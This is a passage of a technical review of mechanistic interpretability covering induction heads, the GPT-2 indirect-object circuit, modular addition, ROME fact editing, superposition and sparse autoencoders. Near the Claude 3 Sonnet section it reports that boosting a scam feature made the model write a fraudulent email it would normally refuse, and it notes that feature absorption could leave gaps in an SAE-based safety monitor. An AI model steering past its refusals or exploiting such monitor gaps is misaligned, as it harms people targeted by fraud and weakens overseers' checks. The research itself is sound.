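Here $A(b,a)$ is the attention weight from $b$ to $a$, $x_a$ is the embedding of $a$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices, and $e_c$ is the final vector of parameters for the word $c$.

The formula predicts a specific kind of mistake. The current token $b$ affects only the attention weight, and the next token $c$ affects only the other factor. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

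Elhage and colleagues are cautious about saying that they fully understand one-layer, attention-only transformers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of effects for a single attention head has 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens. Every entry has a meaning, but nobody can keep them all in mind, much as with the 5-gram model of Jozefowicz and colleagues.

By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model mainly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with choosing pronouns and verb forms. Such a head could help a model choose "are" over "is" after "keys".

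With two layers, heads can work together because second-layer heads read a residual stream that first-layer heads have already added to. An earlier head can change where a later head attends (through its queries or keys) or what it copies (through its values). In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the important interactions changed the later heads' keys and produced the induction head.

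### The induction head, step by step

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head makes "B" more likely to come next. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Take the text "A B C A". Suppose the residual stream has six entries at each position. The first three identify the token at that position, with (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The last three start at zero. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the last three entries. The vector at B now also records that A came before it.

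The induction head in the next layer uses the last three entries as its key and the first three, multiplied by 5, as its query. At the final A, the query is (5, 0, 0).

| Position | Token | Residual stream after the first layer | Key | Query · key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
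| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 |

Almost all the attention goes to position 2, because the token before it matches the current token. If the value is the first three entries, the head's output is about (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which raises the score of B. A one-layer model can't do this because, without the previous-token head, the vector at B contains nothing about A.

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. When there was no earlier copy, they attended to a marker at the start of the text, which served as a default position, like the separators in BERT.

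The same behaviour can come from a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 also has induction heads that use position. An earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the current A, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. The induction head's attention map would look the same with either mechanism.

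### Do these heads explain learning from context?

Language models predict the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning, though the term often refers more narrowly to a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. They measured how much lower the model's error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

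"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It measured how much lower a model's loss, in nats, was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this improvement jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. An improvement of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at the later position ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$). Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, formed during the same period, while one-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump.

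The models' predictions changed as the theory would suggest. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, in proportions set by training, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training.

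They also ablated heads one at a time in the small models. In those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They did not run ablations on the large models, so the evidence gets weaker with size, as their own ratings show:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
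| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language when the text repeated a sentence in English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current line, even when the words differed. These heads also passed the test on random tokens, so it is plausible that induction heads account for much of large models' ability to learn from context, but a few examples can't show how much. Larger models have more heads and can combine them in more ways, and Olsson and colleagues point out that other combinations may form at the same time as induction heads. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* notes that researchers still know relatively little about why a model has several of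 these heads and why they appear so suddenly.

### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In their main example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A program could get this right by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains.

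The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the computation. Ordinarily, patching an early head can change everything after it, so it doesn't show which later component responded. In path patching, researchers take a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let it affect only one chosen receiver, while the other heads keep their original outputs. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that directly affected the final scores. They then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and continued back towards the input.

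| Type of head | Number | Attends | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | from each word to the one before | marks the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | from the second "John" to the word after the first | sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | from the last word to the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
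| Name mover | 3 | from the last word to "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | from the last word to "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | varies | takes over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested individual heads by calculating what each would write if it attended only to one name. For name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

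The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") could be passing on either which name to avoid or where that name is. To find out which, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentences used random names but repeated them in the same places, the score difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept "John" as the repeated name but swapped the first two names, it fell to −0.99, which means the model now scored "John" higher. The heads therefore mostly pass on a position. Their attention maps can't show this, because the heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first.

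### How complete is the circuit?

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, rather than with zero. The average preserves the information that a name belongs in the gap but removes the information about which name it should be. The circuit kept 87% of the original score difference.

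This faithfulness test was easy to pass. A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads of some other types, did about as well.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers together, other heads started to copy "Mary" to the output, and the score difference fell by only 5%. Ablation alone would therefore have made the name movers seem unimportant. The researchers labelled the eight most influential of these other heads backup name movers. Before the ablation, the eight had behaved in various ways, and only four closely resembled name movers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity, but they didn't test this.

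A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But a program that searched for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09, almost as large as the entire effect. So the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

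It also leaves out the MLPs, which ran unchanged in every experiment. Ablating the MLPs after the first layer one at a time did little harm, but ablating them all at once made the model fail.

Because the circuit relies on finding the repeated name, Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 small would struggle when both names were repeated, and it did. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of "John", the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. The figure was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

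### Addition as rotation

The most complete account from these years is of a much smaller network. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 4 heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, as a clock goes from 12 back to 1.

The network turned each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, its embeddings represent $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and likewise for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine them to get the position of the sum:

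$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This step needs only a weighted sum, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer and can be stored as weights. The score is highest when $c$ equals $a + b$, plus or minus a multiple of 113.

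A smaller example uses 7 in place of 113, with $k = 1$. For 3 + 6, the two angles are 3/7 and 6/7 of a full turn. They add up to 9/7 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 2/7. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other answers score below zero.

A single frequency barely separates some of the 113 possible answers. If $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score 1.4.

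Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation and found that the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in activation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced its error by 70%, but in the indirect-object circuit, removing everything outside the circuit reduced the score difference by 13%.

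The network learned its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but only began to solve new problems reliably after about 10,000. Unlike accuracy, measurements based on the five frequencies show that the rotation method was forming gradually for most of that time, alongside the memorised answers. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised part.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network trained on this task, so it isn't unique to transformers. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what their network was supposed to compute, and the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Researchers studying how a network predicts ordinary text have no formula to compare it with.

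### Where a model keeps its facts

Attention heads can copy "Mary" from the text, but a model that completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" has to get "France" from its parameters. The MLPs are an obvious place to look, since they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP formula in a way that suggests how they could store facts. Leaving out the biases, it is

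$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which is its list of input weights, and a value $v_i$, its list of output weights. The function $f$ is the nonlinear step. The better the residual stream matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds back to the stream. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and its value vector extends 1.5 along the output direction for "France" and 0.1 along the one for "England". If we ignore later layers and rescaling, the neuron adds 3 to the score for "France" and 0.2 to the score for "England".

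An MLP's keys and values are fixed parameters, unlike those of an attention head, which change with every text. A layer typically has four times as many of these key-value pairs as the residual stream has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) summarizes Geva and colleagues' finding that the keys detect particular patterns in the input and the values correspond to probability distributions over the vocabulary. The formula doesn't guarantee either property, since it holds for any MLP, including an untrained one.

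### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a kind of patching called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They ran the model on a sentence such as the one about Macron and saved its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the name, which made "France" much less likely. They then restored the saved activations a few at a time and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. Restoring the MLP activations in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect.

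Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts at that place. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key into a value. Let $k_*$ be the vector of neuron activations at the end of "Emmanuel Macron", and $v_*$ an output that makes the model say "England". The simplest change to $W$ that produces this output is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

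Multiplying $W + \Delta$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and any key at right angles to $k_*$ gives the same output as before. Keys in real models overlap, so ROME uses an adjusted $\Delta$ that disturbs other stored associations less.

A good edit should work when the question is worded differently, without changing related facts. After an edit that connects Macron with England, the model should still connect other French presidents with France. Meng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Ordinary further training always made GPT-J give the new answer, but also made it answer nearly 90% of the prompts about related subjects wrongly. ROME did well on both requirements. It worked best when it edited the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the facts are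 stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) undermined that conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best for editing it. This is probably because every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new association, but the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

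ROME can be useful for changing facts even if the original facts were stored somewhere other than where it makes its edits. But many later methods adopted its assumption about location along with its technique. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes ROME and its successors as relying on causal tracing to find facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

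### What circuit benchmarks measure

Most of the circuits from this period explain how models handle short prompts built from templates, and the models were small even by the standards of the time. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected which name the model chose, but not all of these heads attended to the names.

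Researchers still use the indirect-object task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because the model sometimes fails, and found that GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of the paper's prompts correctly. The circuit may no longer be a fair test for AI systems that search for circuits, because it is now so well known that they could be repeating what they learned about it in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main types of attention head in the circuit and gives the positions of some of them in GPT-2 small.

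Researchers have also automated the search, since patching connections one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, with about 11,000 possible connections between an earlier component and a later one. Two common methods, EAP and EAP-IG, use calculus to estimate the effect of patching many connections together. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activations from a weighted sum of earlier components' activations, without intervening on the model. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the method treats the remaining weights as connections.

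Yin and colleagues compared the three methods on InterpBench, a benchmark with 16 artificial tasks and the indirect-object task. The benchmark scores each method by counting the connections that differ between the circuit it finds and a reference circuit. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the other two and much faster. But calculating this score requires already knowing the right circuit, so it is little help in judging how complete a newly found circuit in a large model would be. And because CircuitLasso only observes activations, its results can reflect correlation rather than use, as with neuron B in the earlier example. Yin and colleagues therefore present the results as a map of which components depend on which, not as measurements of causal effects.

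Better search methods also can't make the components easier to interpret. Yin and colleagues note that circuits made of individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

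## Superposition and sparse autoencoders: a dictionary for activations, 2022 to 2026

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. From 2022 on, many researchers tried to explain why networks develop such neurons and to find a better unit of analysis.

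### Two hypotheses about directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. How far a vector extends along the direction shows how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation vector $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

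$$h \approx \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \alpha_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength in the current text. Under the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way. The success of linear probes and steering supports the weak version. But the network that adds numbers modulo 113 places each number on a circle, which a single direction can't represent. Barez and colleagues therefore call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

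The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that a model stores more features than its vectors have entries. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with others. The overlap can be small, since two random vectors of length 1 in that space typically have a dot product only about 0.04 above or below zero. But with more features than neurons, many features must share each neuron, which would make the neurons polysemantic.

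### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training really produces this arrangement. Their tiny networks had to compress a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU is the nonlinear step that replaces negative results with zero. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had to store five equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature was active 5% of the time. The network gave each feature a direction, and the five directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

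We can work out how much these directions interfere. Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and give each direction a length of 1. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is then 0.31, and that of two directions further apart is −0.81. To read off a feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. The table shows the results when the features present each have a value of 1:

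| Reading for | Only A present | A and B present | A and C present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, ReLU removes the false readings for C and D because they are negative. The readings of 0.31 for B and E remain, but a negative bias can remove them. If the network makes its directions slightly longer, so that every reading is multiplied by 1.45, and uses a bias of −0.45, A comes out as 1 and the other four as 0. (The bias in the trained networks was smaller, since one this large would also wipe out weak values of A.)

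The same correction fails when two features are present. When A and B are present, both come out as 1.45. With A and C, the network recovers neither and gives 0.45 for B, which is absent.

Such collisions are rare if the features are rarely active. When each of five independent features is active 5% of the time, two or more are active at once in only 2.3% of cases. A network that stored just two features, at right angles, would make no such errors, but it would miss at least one of the other three features in 14% of cases. If every feature were active half the time, collisions would occur in 81% of cases. In a related experiment, where the five features differed in importance and were always active, the trained network stored only the two most important.

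The nonlinear step is essential because nothing else removes the false readings. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. They showed that superposition can arise in training, but considered it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition, because they can also arise without it. Suppose one of four equally common features is present each time, and each feature is followed by its own word. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the network must guess among three words in the other cases, and its average error is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.82$. If the neuron is on for the first two features, the network always guesses between two words, and its error is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Training therefore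 favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons in real networks stayed polysemantic even when only one neuron could be active at a time. In 2026 some researchers argued that earlier work had misread many neurons as polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model uses superposition, researchers know neither the feature directions nor which features are present in a given text. Recovering five numbers from two is normally impossible, but it becomes possible if nearly all of the five are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this sparsity. It is a separate network that researchers train on a language model's activations, leaving the language model's own parameters unchanged.

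The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates a strength for each feature in its dictionary. The second half, the decoder, adds up the feature directions in those proportions to rebuild the activation vector:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$
$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $x$ is now the language model's activation vector, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the biases and the directions $d_i$ to reduce the loss

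$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its size. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0), and the activation vector is (3, 4). If the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with no biases, the weighted sums are 5, −1.4 and −3. ReLU turns the two negative sums into zero. The decoder then computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly the original activation vector.

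Strengths of 6, 1 and 1.2 would also give exactly (3, 4). But with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty for those is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for the single feature, so training pushes the SAE toward the single feature. The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strong features are, a problem known as shrinkage. For example, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

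Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, they look at the texts that activate each feature, or have a language model do so, and propose a description. They then test the description, ideally by changing the feature's strength while running the model being studied.

### Arabic script in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and mostly studied the one with 4,096 features.

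One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in this script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Someone inspecting neurons would have missed it, because the neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of other non-English languages.

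The researchers also trained a second transformer from different random starting values, then trained a separate SAE on its activations. One feature in the new dictionary had activations that correlated at 0.91 with those of the first Arabic feature. This close match suggests that the feature reflects something both models had learned.

Bricken and colleagues chose this example partly because it is easy to check whether a character is Arabic. The feature didn't cover all Arabic text. In their random samples, it was inactive on the prefix that means "the", where another Arabic feature was active.

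### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of a public demonstration, reports that turning the feature up made the model's replies focus on the bridge.

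Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the interpretation of another feature by comparing the inputs that activated it. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, so it might have detected typos or something specific to Python. But it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, and not to the misspelling in an English sentence. It responded to division by zero too, which isn't a misspelling. They concluded that the feature represented a broad range of errors in code. When they turned it up on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the error.

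The features differed from the model's individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues sampled features from the smallest SAE and found that, for 82% of them, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Using short descriptions, a language model also predicted the activations of 100 random features more accurately than those of 100 random neurons.

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, biological weapons and scams. Turning up the scam feature made the model write a fraudulent email, which it would normally refuse to do. The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model needs to represent lies to understand a story about a liar.

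### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations. To find out how much the unexplained part matters, researchers can run a language model on the SAE's reconstruction in place of its own activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with GPT-4 and an SAE of 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

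The usual score for this test would have made the SAE look nearly perfect, at 98.2%. That score compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by replacing all the activations with zeros. If a model's normal error is 2, its error with zeros is 12, and its error with the reconstruction is 2.2, the SAE has avoided 9.8 of the 10 points of damage and scores 98%. But setting the whole residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, and an increase from 2 to 2.2 can be a large setback for a language model.

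The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were much more likely to have their own features. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. Finding every feature in every layer might take far more computing power than it took to train Claude.

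Many features in a large dictionary never activate. In the 34-million-feature SAE, about 65% were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this share to 7% in their GPT-4 SAE, partly by adding a second training loss that gave inactive features something to reconstruct. They also replaced the penalty on feature strength with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This avoids shrinkage because training no longer penalizes strong features.

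Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better explanations, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one feature each by having a separate entry for every possible vector, which would explain nothing.

### Features that split, disappear or change

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be useful, for example if a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it means that no dictionary size gives the definitive list of what the model represents.

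Feature absorption is more troublesome because it creates exceptions that are hard to notice. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word encodes its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present with a strength of 1. If an SAE uses a separate feature for each, the penalty is $2\lambda$. If it uses one feature that points along the sum of the two directions, that feature needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally accurate, but the "starts with S" feature no longer responds to *short*. Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe for the first letter and looking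 for words where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. A safety monitor based on a single SAE feature could have similar gaps.

Rewording a sentence can also deactivate features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features, the rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% as they enlarged the SAE and let more features be active at once. For common features, it remained above 95%.

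Huang and colleagues then varied dictionary size and the number of active features separately. Dictionary size made little difference, but raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 reduced the figure for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though it improved the reconstruction. Many rare features were only just strong enough to be among the $k$ that the SAE keeps, so a small change in wording could push them out. An extra training objective that kept features ranked above their closest competitors raised the figure by 8.83 percentage points, which suggests that many of the losses were avoidable, though some rare features may track the exact wording and should disappear when the wording changes.

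Even two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. Barez and colleagues add that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. That stability may be why the Arabic feature turned up twice.

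This instability is a problem for the view that SAE features are the model's own units. If feature directions overlap a lot, different sparse sums can approximate the same vector about equally well, and the SAE's loss doesn't favor the one the model uses.

### Readable features in random networks

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT produced readable patterns about as often as its neurons did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of those models with random weights.

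To score the features, the researchers had another language model write a description of each feature from texts that activated it. They then gave the same model new texts with some tokens marked and had it judge, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

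A random network can produce readable features without having learned anything, because its input is text. If the network produces similar activations for every occurrence of "cabinet", an SAE can find a "cabinet" feature, and the description "the word *cabinet*" will score well.

In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The scores missed this difference, though they separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. The experiment shows that a high average score for readability is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that Claude's code-error feature is an illusion, since that feature covered many kinds of mistake and changed the model's output when researchers altered it.

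### Simple probes and prompts as competitors

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the practical value of SAEs by comparing probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on ordinary activations. It focused on conditions in which a good dictionary ought to help, such as very few examples, incorrect labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did better on some data sets but had no consistent advantage.

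*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering two Gemma 2 models towards them. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data, better than probes built from a few SAE features did. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

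An earlier comparison had favoured SAEs. Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtracting activations, using only the few examples that had helped them find each SAE feature. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer Claude as intended. But having so few examples put this simpler method at a disadvantage, and the researchers doubted whether the SAEs' advantage would matter in practice.

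The SAE has a harder task than the probe in these comparisons. Researchers train a probe with labels for the concept it has to detect, while an SAE has to divide up all the activations without labels for the concepts they will later look for. This difference explains the results, but it doesn't change the advice from Barez and colleagues to use probes and other supervised methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

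### Better variants and unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that later versions fix faults in the early ones. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, which reduces shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero. Batch TopK sets one limit on active features for a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can have more. These variants reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but Barez and colleagues note that such gains don't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

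Other researchers instead fine-tune the language model together with the SAE, pushing the feature directions toward right angles to one another so that each activation vector has only one description. This makes the dictionaries more reliable, but they describe the fine-tuned model, which may work differently from the original.

The stronger reply is that SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do while the word is still in its input, and it answered that it had. They noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among the active ones. When they increased that feature's activation, Claude gave the word and said it couldn't really forget it. They say they might not have thought to test for that concept in advance.

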